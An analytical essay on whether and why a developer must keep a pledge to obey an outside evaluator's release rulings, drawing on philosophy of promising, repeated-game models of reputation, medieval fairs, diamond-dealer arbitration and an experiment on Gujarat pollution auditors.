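Philosophers disagree about why anyone must keep a promise, and their theories treat an unknown ruling differently.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that promising is a human invention. People who need each other's help at different times, such as neighbours whose crops ripen on different days, gain from having a form of words that stakes the speaker's reputation on keeping his word. On this view, an open-ended promise binds if people have a useful practice of making such promises. Businesses, for example, have a practice of agreeing in advance to arbitrate disputes. Outside evaluation of new technologies is too recent to have a well-established practice, so people may reasonably disagree about what a company has committed to. Hume's theory also has difficulty explaining why a secret breach would be wrong if it left the practice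 undamaged. He later acknowledged this problem when he described a "sensible knave" who keeps the general rules and profits from the exceptions.

T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that the obligation comes from the assurance one person gives another. If I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be assured of it, and we both understand this, then I must do it unless you release me or I have some special justification. On this view, the developer is bound even though it could not foresee the ruling, because that uncertainty is why its partners wanted assurance. But a company with a long record of broken pledges gives its partners no assurance, so on this theory it would seem to owe less than an honest company that used the same words. Critics have also called the theory circular, since the main reason to feel assured by a promise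 may be that the speaker is already obliged to keep it.

Raz treated promising as the use of a normative power, an ability to change one's own duties by communicating an intention to do so. Moore traces the concept to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who separated duties from the powers that create or cancel them. Under this distinction, a company that pledges deference gives the evaluator a power to create duties to hold back particular systems, but it has no such duty until the evaluator rules. A promise can bind even if nobody believes it, but the speaker must communicate an intention to be bound. A company that announces a practice "as an experiment" has arguably not done so.

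Moore doubts that exclusionary reasons can do everything Raz wanted them to. He notes that Raz's 2014 article on promises paid little attention to exclusionary reasons and concentrated on whether promises give content-independent reasons. Moore also describes a more deflationary view, which the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has defended. On this view, a promise may create no new obligation and only give the promisor evidence that the decision it made before temptation arose was the better one. A deference pledge would then be a record of what the company thought about the evaluator when no money depended on the answer. That record would no longer be good evidence if the company later learned something important about the evaluator.

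On most of these theories, not knowing what the ruling will be does not by itself cancel the obligation to accept it. People who buy a share in an unknown outcome generally have to accept the outcome, provided they knew it was unknown. The obligation is more doubtful when a ruling is far outside what either side had in mind, for example if an evaluator that was asked to consider weapons stopped a release because it disliked the company's politics. The developer could fairly claim that it never gave the evaluator power over that question.

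### The rationality of following through

Even a company that accepts the obligation may wonder whether it is rational to obey the ruling when the time comes. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) isolates this problem. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you earn the money, you will have it before you are due to drink, and you do not have to drink to keep it. Tricks such as betting a friend that you will drink are against the rules.

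In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you win money if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. When the afternoon comes, you will have no reason to drink it, because the money will already be in your account or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Kavka concluded that you cannot intend to do what you know you will have no reason to do, so you cannot win the money. By the same reasoning, if a company can see that it will have no reason to obey an unwelcome ruling, it cannot sincerely intend to obey, and its promise is insincere from the start.

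David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, thought it could be rational to drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed judging an action as part of the plan it belongs to. On this view, a person should carry out an assurance if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never given it. Drinking the toxin meets this test because the million dollars is worth more to her than avoiding the illness.

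Gauthier's test appears to excuse the developer in the earlier example from obeying a stop. If it obeys, it has only the partners' 4, whereas without a pledge it would have released the system and expected about 6.5, so it is worse off than if it had never promised. Gauthier similarly held that a person whose threat has failed to deter need not carry it out. The answer changes if the pledge covers a series of systems and the partners pay 4 for each. Each pass then leaves the developer 4 better off than it would have been without the pledge, and each stop leaves it about 2.5 worse off, so after one earlier pass it can obey a stop and still be ahead overall. A developer that reasons like Gauthier is therefore considerably more likely to keep a pledge covering many releases than a pledge covering one.

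The British philosopher Richard Holton offers another defence of persistence in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He argues that a resolution is an intention people form to withstand later temptation, and that it can be rational to keep to it without reconsidering, even if reconsidering would lead them to drop it. For example, a runner who has resolved to go out every morning does well not to reconsider when it rains. This argument suits individuals better than companies, because when a ruling costs a company a large sum, its directors will meet to discuss it, and investors may insist that they do. A company could still decide beforehand which events would justify reconsidering its promise, and exclude lost revenue.

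Kavka's puzzle also involves no promise to anyone, and nobody will suffer if the person offered the toxin pours it away. The developer, however, has taken its partners' money in return for its promise. If that gives it a reason to obey, it can foresee having that reason and so can sincerely intend to do what it says.

### Whether a company can owe a promise

All of this assumes that a company can have obligations. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups can. Part of their case rests on a voting problem. Suppose three directors must decide whether their pledge requires them to hold back a system. It does if the system falls within the pledge's scope and the evaluator's report amounts to a stop.

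| | Is the system within the scope? | Does the report amount to a stop? | Must the company hold the system back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A board that wants to be consistent must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. If it votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows, for example, it will hold the system back although two of the three directors think it need not. List and Pettit infer that the views of a group organised in this way cannot simply be derived from those of its members. They consider a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about what is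 at stake, and controls what it does. Most large companies seem to meet these conditions.

People treat a company's debts as still owed after its treasurer retires. I find this hard to reconcile with the view that only people have obligations, which a sceptic could hold even after accepting the voting problem. On that view, directors who joined after the promise could cancel it without breaking any promise of their own.

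The people who relied on the pledge were relying on the company, which used it to gain their money or trust. New directors may not have made the promise personally, but they take over those gains with the office and have agreed to run the organisation that made it.

This reasoning assumes that the original speaker had the authority to commit the company. The promise may also fail to carry over if the company is sold. A merger ordinarily transfers a company's legal liabilities, but a buyer who acquires only its assets often does not take them on. An unenforceable pledge is at least as easy for a buyer to avoid, unless it requires any buyer to adopt it.

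### Experiments on promises

Economists have tested whether people keep promises that nobody enforces. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, describes experiments in which groups of eight people invested tokens either at a fixed return or in a shared resource whose returns diminished as the group invested more. Each person gained by investing more in the resource than was good for the group. In the version with larger endowments, groups that could not communicate earned about 21% of the maximum net yield from the resource. One chance to talk raised this to about 55%, and repeated chances to about 73%, although nobody enforced any agreements.

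In other sessions, players could pay a fee to fine one another. When they could not also talk, the fees and fines wiped out the gain. Groups that discussed the problem once and chose to adopt a system of fines reached about 93%, or 90% after subtracting the fees and fines. Because these groups chose the system, they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Still, talking alone achieved far more than Hobbes's remark would suggest, though groups did best when they also agreed to fine one another.

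In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied pairs of strangers. Player A could end the game with $5 for each player or leave the outcome to player B, who could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A received nothing, A could not tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled an unlucky number. Without messages, 56% of A players left the outcome to B, and 44% of B players chose to roll. When B could first send A a written message, the figures rose to 74% and 67%. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the change to guilt. They argued that a B who has promised to roll believes that A expects it, and dislikes disappointing A.

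Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested this explanation against a simpler one, that people dislike breaking their word. Pairs exchanged messages before a similar game, and Vanberg then switched half of the players to new partners. Only the player making the choice knew about the switch, and that player could read what the new partner had been told. A player might therefore face someone who expected generosity because of another person's promise. About three-quarters of players rolled, the generous choice, after making a promise themselves, but only a little over half did so when the promise was another person's. If guilt about disappointed expectations were the whole explanation, players would have treated both kinds of partner equally well.

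Vanberg's result is relevant to succession in companies. A new chief executive resembles a switched player, facing people whose expectations rest on someone else's promise. If people are reluctant to break a promise largely because they made it themselves, a successor may feel much less of that reluctance, even if the company is still bound by the promise. The comparison is loose, since Vanberg's players did not belong to a common organisation whose commitments they had agreed to take over.

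Players in all these experiments risked small sums and decided for themselves. A firm's decision may involve billions and pass through lawyers, managers and directors, each of whom can regard someone else as responsible for breaking the promise. Firms also choose who decides, and can remove an executive who takes a pledge more seriously than the investors do. The players also knew exactly what they were promising. None of them agreed to do whatever a third person might later demand, so we cannot infer from the results how often people would obey a ruling that they could not foresee and believed to be wrong.

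## How reputation can make deference pay

In most of those experiments, the players never dealt with each other again, but a company usually deals with the same customers, insurers and recruiters for years. It may obey an unwelcome ruling because it wants them to trust it next time, even if nobody inside the company feels bound by the promise. Economists call a promise self-enforcing if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even when no outsider enforces it.

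### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose the developer in the earlier example builds one system after another. Before each one, its partners pay it 4 if it has always obeyed the evaluator. If it ever releases a system that the evaluator stopped, they never pay again.

With the earlier figures, the partners' trust is worth 2.3 a round to the developer, and releasing a stopped system gains it 6.54. Its choice depends on how much it cares about later rounds, which economists express with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payment of 1 in the next round is worth δ today, a payment of 1 in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. The trust that the developer would lose is therefore worth

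2.3 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2.3 × δ / (1 − δ).

The developer does better to obey if this is at least 6.54. More generally, if G is the gain from one breach and V is the value of trust in each later round, the promise is self-enforcing when

G ≤ V × δ / (1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ G / (G + V).

Here the developer will defer only if δ is at least 6.54 / 8.84, or about 0.74. If a round lasts a year, a developer that wants a return of more than about 35% a year on its money will overrule the evaluator. A more patient developer, with δ = 0.9, values the trust it would lose at 20.7, about three times what it would gain by overruling the evaluator.

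With δ at 0.9, the partners do not have to notice every breach. The developer will still obey if it thinks they have at least a 32% chance of finding out. If they are sure to notice, they can also forgive a breach after four rounds without payment. The developer then loses about 7.1, which is enough to deter it. If they stop paying for only three rounds, it loses about 5.6, which is less than it gains from the breach.

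When the condition holds, trust can last once it exists, but it may never arise. If the partners never pay, the developer has no reason to obey the evaluator, so the partners are right not to trust the developer.

### Rising stakes, last rounds and short-lived firms

Suppose one system would earn 30 instead of 10, while later systems go back to 10. Overruling a stop gains the developer 26.54 this time, so δ must be at least 0.92 for obeying to pay. A developer with δ = 0.9 that has obeyed every earlier stop will overrule this one. Its partners expected it to obey because of its good record, but it built that record when it had less to gain from overruling.

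If the prize rises permanently to 30, even a perfectly patient developer abandons the pledge, because obeying the evaluator would cost it 6.9 a round on average and the partners pay only 4. The pledge stops being worth making once the usual prize passes about 18.8. But if the partners' payments and the losses from danger grow as fast as the prize, the promise becomes easier to keep, because future trust is then worth more than present trust.

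A known last round weakens the promise more than a large prize does. If everyone knows that the tenth system will be the last, the developer has no future trust to protect and will overrule an evaluator's decision to stop. The partners foresee this and refuse to pay in the tenth round. The developer therefore has nothing to lose in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

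This unravelling requires everyone to know when the end will come. More often, a company only suspects it may not survive. If it values next year's money at 95% of this year's but has a 75% chance of still being in business, its effective δ is 0.71, which is too low. An 80% chance would give 0.76, which is just enough. A company in financial trouble therefore has less reason to keep its promise just when it most needs the revenue. An executive who expects to leave soon may be equally impatient, even if the company is healthy.

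### A superior who can always overrule

In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy apply this reasoning to relations inside a firm. They argue that a boss cannot give a subordinate a contractual right to decide, because the boss can always overturn the decision. Formal authority therefore stays with the boss. But the boss can promise to ratify whatever the subordinate decides, and may keep that promise to preserve the future benefits of delegation. For example, a subordinate who expects approval has more reason to search hard for good projects. The subordinate then has informal authority for as long as the boss finds it worthwhile to keep the promise.

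A company that pledges to defer to an evaluator is in the boss's position. It still has the legal power to release the system, and its engineers will probably follow its instructions, so the evaluator's authority over releases is informal.

Baker and colleagues compare what happens when the parties have different information. Better information can improve a decision, but it also changes the temptation to break the promise. So far, the developer has known only that the evaluator said stop, so it expected to earn 6.54 from a release. Suppose instead that its own scientists can tell for certain whether a system is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system would earn it 5, so it will obey if δ is at least 0.68, but releasing a safe one would earn it 10, which raises the required δ to at least 0.81.

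A developer with δ = 0.78 would thus keep its pledge if it knew only the ruling, but would break it on learning that the evaluator had stopped a safe system. The partners might not object to that release if they knew what the developer knew, but they cannot check, and a developer that only wanted the money would also call its system safe.

### Reputation when nobody can foresee the question

The economist David Kreps takes up the problem of unforeseen events in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). He starts with a buyer who decides whether to trust a seller, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. If the same seller plays many rounds, the condition derived above applies. Kreps then supposes that each seller stays in business for only one round, but trades under a name that can be bought and sold. Buyers trust the name until an owner abuses their trust, and the name then becomes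 worthless.

In the running example, with δ at 0.9, a trusted name is worth 23. Its owner earns an extra 2.3 this round and can sell the name next round for 23, which is worth 20.7 today. An owner who overrules the evaluator gains 6.54 but loses the 20.7 from the sale. An owner who will keep the company for only one round therefore has as much reason to obey as one who will keep it forever.

This gives new executives and owners a financial reason to keep a predecessor's promise, even if they feel little reluctance to break it. It works only if the next buyer wants the company for its reputation, because a buyer who wants only the patents will pay little for a record of kept promises.

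A reputation for delivering goods on time is easy to understand, because everyone knows what late delivery is. But if something happens that nobody imagined, people have no agreed standard for judging what the firm did. Kreps suggested that a firm can instead build a reputation for applying a general principle. Employees who accept an employer's authority do not know what the employer will ask of them, but they may trust it to decide in a familiar way. The principle and the ways the firm teaches it are a large part of what Kreps meant by corporate culture.

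The principle has to be simple enough for people to check afterwards whether the firm followed it. The firm may therefore keep applying the principle to cases it fits badly, because outsiders might mistake a sensible exception for a breach. Obeying the evaluator is one such simple principle, and it too works badly when the evaluator is wrong. Kreps regarded his theory as unfinished because economists still lacked a framework for dealing with the unforeseen.

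Vague promises are harder to police because people misjudge whether anyone has broken them. Suppose the developer promises only to "act responsibly". In each round that it keeps its word, there is a 10% chance that its partners wrongly conclude it didn't. If it breaks its word, they notice half the time. With δ still at 0.9, their trust is worth 12.1 to the developer instead of 23, because it expects to lose that trust by accident before long. Misbehaving raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 50%, an expected loss of about 4.4. The developer would gain 6.54 by misbehaving, so it breaks a vague promise that it would have kept if the wording had been clear.

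### Judges without power to compel

These calculations assume that the partners usually learn what the developer did. Medieval merchants who traded with strangers from distant towns often lacked this information. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a judge could help these merchants without the power to imprison cheats or seize their goods.

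They begin with a single trade, in which each merchant can be honest or cheat. The table gives one merchant's payoffs.

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant is honest | 1 | −β |
| Merchant cheats | α | 0 |

Since α is greater than 1, a merchant gains more by cheating an honest partner than by being honest. If everyone could see everyone else's conduct, merchants could deter cheating even if no two of them ever met twice, because a cheat's next partner would punish him for it. But in the model, merchants always meet strangers and know nothing about their past, so they all cheat unless some institution informs them.

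The judge keeps records and settles disputes. Each round has six steps:

1. Query. Before trading, each merchant may pay Q to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgements.
2. Trade. The two merchants deal honestly or cheat.
3. Complaint. A victim may complain at a cost of C, but only if he made a query first.
4. Judgement. The judge awards the victim J if the complaint is justified. In the basic model he never makes a mistake.
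5. Payment. The cheat may pay, which costs him f(J), or refuse, which costs him nothing immediately. Paying may cost him more than the victim receives, since it can be expensive to move wealth.
6. Record. The judge permanently records any judgement that the cheat does not pay.

Merchants deal honestly only with people who have made a query and have no unpaid judgements. Milgrom and colleagues prove that nobody gains by departing from these rules if

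(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The left-hand side is the value of future honest trade, which brings in 1 − Q a round. It must at least equal the cost of paying the judgement, or a cheat will leave rather than pay. The judgement must also cost the cheat at least as much as he gained by cheating, and give the victim enough to make complaining worthwhile.

One of their numerical examples only just meets these conditions. A cheat gets 7 from a trade in which honesty would have brought him 1. A query costs a third, a complaint costs 3, half of any wealth transferred is lost, and δ is 0.9. An award of 3 then costs the cheat 6, which cancels his gain from cheating and covers the victim's costs. Honest trade earns him two-thirds per period after the query, and at this δ his future trade is worth 9 times that, also 6, so he pays. If the judge awarded 4, the cheat would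 have to give up 8 and would refuse, and victims who expected this would stop complaining.

A judge without force therefore cannot impose a penalty larger than the value of remaining in good standing. Likewise, a company will not obey an evaluator's ruling, even a correct one, if obeying would hurt it more than losing its partners' trust.

The rule about queries also discourages merchants from saving the fee and relying on others to watch for cheats. A merchant who makes no query cannot complain, so his partner will cheat him. He therefore checks his partner's record to protect himself, which also helps keep cheats out of everyone else's trades. The record is easy to use because he needs to know only whether a judgement remains unpaid, not what the dispute was about. Partners of a company that has made a deference pledge could similarly use a list of the rulings it has ignored.

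Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge, who threatens to report a merchant falsely unless he pays a bribe. The merchant may refuse because he expects a judge who has collected one bribe to keep demanding more, and the judge then gains nothing and loses a customer. This defence works only if the temptation to cheat is smaller than it can be with an honest judge. With the figures above, a cheat must gain no more than about 6.3 from a trade, so the example that works with an honest judge fails with this one. Milgrom and colleagues thought the hardest problem would be stopping a merchant with an unpaid judgement from bribing the judge to hide it, and they did not solve it.

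### What happened at the Champagne fairs

The model is partly inspired by the fairs of Champagne, which were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Merchants from Flanders and northern France traded cloth and wool there for spices and luxuries from Italian and Provençal traders. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that merchants at the fairs did not have to make queries, but argue that the fairs served the same purpose by refusing entry to anyone in bad standing.

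The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject this account. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011), they found that the fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. By 1174 they had also appointed fair-wardens, who later ran their own court and by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal the wardens' rulings to higher courts, as a Genoese trader did in Paris in 1306. They could also use town and church courts, which competed for their business.

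Edwards and Ogilvie also did not find a private legal code that merchants had written for themselves. In *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, Almendares (2025) notes that some research casts doubt on whether such a code existed in medieval Europe.

The 1990 article acknowledges that a judge might be a local official and that the fairs imprisoned cheats caught on the spot. It tries to explain why merchants paid after they had gone home, where the wardens had no power. Edwards and Ogilvie describe how the wardens wrote to the authorities in a debtor's town and asked them to make him pay. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to exclude everyone under that town's jurisdiction from the fairs. London put them off for seven years over one debt, and Florence for four years over another.

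The wardens seem to have rarely used this threat before about 1260, although the fairs had flourished for eighty years by then. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that a debtor in that period could escape the courts only by staying away from Champagne for ever, and that most merchants would rather pay than lose the trade. This is the repeated-game condition again, except that a merchant who came back without paying faced a court that could seize his goods. In the model, he would face only other merchants' refusal to trade honestly with him. The fairs therefore suggest that the value of future trade can make people obey a court beyond its territory, but they are poor evidence that judges without power can sustain trade.

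The rulers of Champagne may be a better example of a self-enforcing promise. The counts guaranteed protection to all merchants who came to the fairs, and no higher court was likely to make a count keep his word. But the fairs brought him a large income, which gave him good reason to keep it. In 1285 the county passed to Philip IV of France, who later went to war with Flanders and wanted money quickly. In January 1297 his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one fair and sold their goods for the royal treasury. Tax revenue from five of the other fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Philip had gained a large sum at once but lost a valuable source of income, much like the developer that overrules its evaluator when the prize rises to 30.

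### Diamond dealers

In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein (1992) describes a modern tribunal that is closer to the model. It was run by the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Dealers often made binding agreements with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". To join, each dealer had to sign an agreement to submit all future diamond disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators, who were members themselves.

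The arbitrators followed the club's written rules and trade customs where these applied. In complicated cases they drew on common sense, some Jewish law and their business experience, and gave no reasons. In one case a dealer falsely accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered him to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. Dealers had thus promised to accept rulings they could not predict, on questions no rule covered. They often avoided them by settling. Members filed about 150 complaints a year, and the arbitrators decided only thirty or forty.

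Like the judge in the model, the club publicised only unpaid judgements. If a dealer paid promptly, the club kept the case secret. If he had not paid within ten working days, it posted the decision and his picture in the clubrooms. It also informed the other exchanges in a world federation of twenty diamond exchanges, which had agreed to enforce one another's judgements. He stood to lose a great deal, since members of the New York club handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States.

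Secrecy made it easier for a dealer to admit defeat. A company that has pledged to defer to an evaluator might also obey more readily if nobody learned that the evaluator had stopped its system. But then its partners couldn't tell whether the company had obeyed or the evaluator had found nothing wrong that year.

The arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them. Bernstein explains that an expelled dealer may feel free to attack the club in court because he has no future in the club to protect. Retirement could create the same problem. Richman, another scholar of New York's diamond merchants, points to families that pass their businesses and reputations down to their children. A dealer making his last sale still has a reason to be honest if his daughter will trade under his name. The club helped families do this by relaxing its admission rules for members' children and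 their spouses.

Dealers were more formal when a breach would be easy to excuse. A buyer often wrote his offer on a sealed envelope containing the stone, and the offer normally bound him until one o'clock the next day. If he regretted the offer, he could avoid visitors and calls until it expired, then invent an excuse. The club therefore allowed the seller to write an acceptance on the envelope and have a director certify the time. A company's pledge could similarly specify how the evaluator delivers a ruling, so that nobody can later claim not to have received it.

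It is hard to know how much of this depended on reputation alone. New York's courts upheld the promise to arbitrate and could turn an award into an enforceable judgement. Under the club's rules, a losing dealer also owed an extra 15% if the winner had to go to court. Winners rarely went to court. Bernstein notes that doing so would have made the dispute public and badly damaged the loser's reputation, but the loser also knew that he would probably have to pay in the end.

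### When courts let people revoke their promises

American merchants once had much less legal support. Under a rule that American courts inherited from England, either side could cancel an arbitrator's authority at any time before the award. English judges stated the rule in *Vynior's Case* in 1609. A man had signed a £20 bond to accept an arbitrator's award and then withdrawn, and the judges held that he could withdraw but would forfeit the bond. Later law limited such penalties to the other side's actual loss, which was usually hard to prove. In *Tobey v. County of Bristol* (1845), the American judge Joseph Story refused to order a county to arbitrate, even though it had agreed to.

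Courts would normally enforce an award once the arbitrators had made it, but they would not enforce a promise to arbitrate made in advance. A merchant who had agreed to arbitrate all future disputes could withdraw the day before a decision he expected to lose. New York ended this rule in 1920. Congress did the same for maritime and interstate commerce in the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which made written agreements to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable".

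Merchants had set up tribunals long before that. The New York Chamber of Commerce appointed an arbitration committee in 1768, the year it was founded. In a later study, Bernstein traces the cotton industry's private legal system to the mid-nineteenth century, and finds that it has survived large changes in public law and that traders comply promptly with its awards. For roughly the system's first seventy years, cotton traders could seldom have relied on a court to enforce a promise to arbitrate. The economist Bruce Benson argues that commercial arbitration was well established before the new laws, and that merchants kept their promises because their trade associations could expel them.

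But leaders of the New York Chamber of Commerce campaigned for the statutes. They would have had little reason to do so if reputation had always been enough, especially in trade between people who belonged to no common association. The historical record also overrepresents successful arbitration, because a cotton exchange with a working tribunal leaves rule books and written decisions, while a trade in which merchants kept walking out of arbitration leaves little evidence.

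Merchants also gained directly from a system in which everyone obeyed, because a cotton trader who lost one case might bring the next one himself. A developer that has pledged to defer is always the party that the ruling restrains, and it gains only through partners who value its obedience. Cotton disputes were also usually small compared with a lifetime of trading. Bernstein found that traders often punished a lapse by refusing to deal for a while or spreading a little gossip, and then resumed cooperating. Such mild penalties would not deter a company from releasing a system that was worth more than all its later ones.

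## How the evaluator's independence affects the promise

A diamond dealer's colleagues could see whether he had paid what the arbitrators ordered. When a company promises to obey an evaluator, its customers and insurers may also be able to see whether it obeys, but not whether the evaluator has asked for anything difficult. A company that picks the evaluator, pays it or can dismiss it may be able to arrange for rulings that are easy to follow, and then follow them all.

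Suppose a company has 100 systems examined, 20 of them dangerous (these figures are invented). Half the safe systems and half the dangerous ones are major products. The company obeys a stop on a minor product and overrules a stop on a major one. The strict evaluator makes the errors assumed earlier, stopping 10% of safe systems and passing 10% of dangerous ones. The lenient evaluator never stops a major product and stops only the five most obviously dangerous minor ones.

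| Evaluator | Systems stopped | Stops obeyed | Compliance rate | Dangerous systems released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 26 | 13 | 50% | 11 |
| Lenient | 5 | 5 | 100% | 15 |
| Stops nothing | 0 | 0 | None to measure | 20 |

The company follows the same policy throughout, but it looks unreliable under the strict evaluator and perfectly obedient under the lenient one. The public is still safer with the strict evaluator. A company that obeyed the strict evaluator every time would also have a 100% compliance record, and would release only two dangerous systems.

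Counting the stops helps a little, but five stops in 100 could also mean that the company was careful and most of its systems were safe. Compliance rates for international courts are similarly hard to interpret. In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), the American law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo point out that states may take their most sensitive disputes to the tribunals that work best. A good tribunal could then have the same compliance rate as a weak one, or a lower one.

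A developer also risks less by replacing an evaluator than by defying it. If it overrules an evaluator's decision to stop, it could lose its partners' trust, whereas swapping a strict evaluator for a lenient one before the next system is ready breaks no promise, and its partners may go on paying.

### The Gujarat experiment

Checking whether an evaluator is lenient requires someone else to examine the same things. Researchers did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who takes readings on three visits a year.

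The scheme's rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But most of the plants made textiles, and auditing a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

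Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They chose about half at random to stay under the old system and made four changes for the others:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
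3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

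The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from hiring more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70%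 of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

The plants were therefore responding to a regulator that could shut them down. A company without such a regulator might ignore an equally honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had no randomly chosen group without it for comparison. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. Back-checks would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

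Pledges with stated criteria could produce a similar cluster of results just under the limit. If a company promises to hold back any system with an estimated risk above 1%, a compliant evaluator could report 0.9% so that the company can release it. A second evaluator could re-estimate the risk for a random sample of systems, although repeating a judgement about AI risk is much harder than taking another sample of waste water.

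### What the evaluator stands to lose

The repeated-game reasoning that applied to the company also applies to its evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns 1 a round from each of n clients. With δ at 0.9, each client's future business is worth 9. If the evaluator honestly stops a system, it loses that client. If it falsely passes the system, it keeps the client, but with probability p the truth comes out and all its clients leave. The honest stop costs it 9 and the false pass costs it 9 × n × p on average, so the evaluator earns more by being honest only if n × p is greater than 1.

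An evaluator with four clients will be honest if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%. With only one client, it never gains by being honest. Refusing fees does not fully solve this problem, because an evaluator also needs access to the handful of frontier developers it could study, and any of them can refuse.

The calculation assumes that clients will leave an evaluator they know to be inaccurate. In Gujarat, auditors had reason to seek a reputation for leniency because it brought in business. They also had some reason to be accurate, since Duflo and colleagues found some evidence elsewhere that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

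Money may not be the only source of bias. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. This is especially worrying for embedded evaluators, who spend their days among the company's staff. The Gujarat auditors reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so such ties need not prevent honest reporting. But their visits lasted about a day, which gave them less time to form ties than embedded evaluators have.

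An independent evaluator may also be too strict, because a disaster may ruin its reputation if it passes a dangerous system, while nobody may ever find out if it stops a safe one.

### Whether judges should depend on the parties

Posner and Yoo argue that international tribunals work better when they depend on the parties, which at first seems to contradict the Gujarat results. They call a tribunal dependent if the disputing states appoint it for that dispute and need never use its members again. An independent tribunal has judges with fixed terms, and states accept its jurisdiction before they know what the disputes will be.

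One theory of international arbitration holds that a state obeys a ruling only if refusing would leave it worse off. An arbitrator who wants more work must therefore give rulings that both states would rather accept than fight over. He cannot just favour the richer state, because the poorer one would refuse to appoint him next time. A judge with a secure term has less reason to care what the parties will accept. He may follow his moral ideals or serve other states' interests, and the loser may then ignore the ruling.

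Posner and Yoo scored tribunals from 0 to 5 for independence and compared the scores with how often states used and obeyed them. Temporary arbitration panels and the trade panels that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO) scored 0 but seemed to work fairly well. The International Court of Justice did worse in cases where states had accepted its jurisdiction in advance than in cases where they had consented to a particular dispute or under a particular treaty. Their more cautious conclusion was that there is no evidence that independent tribunals do better.

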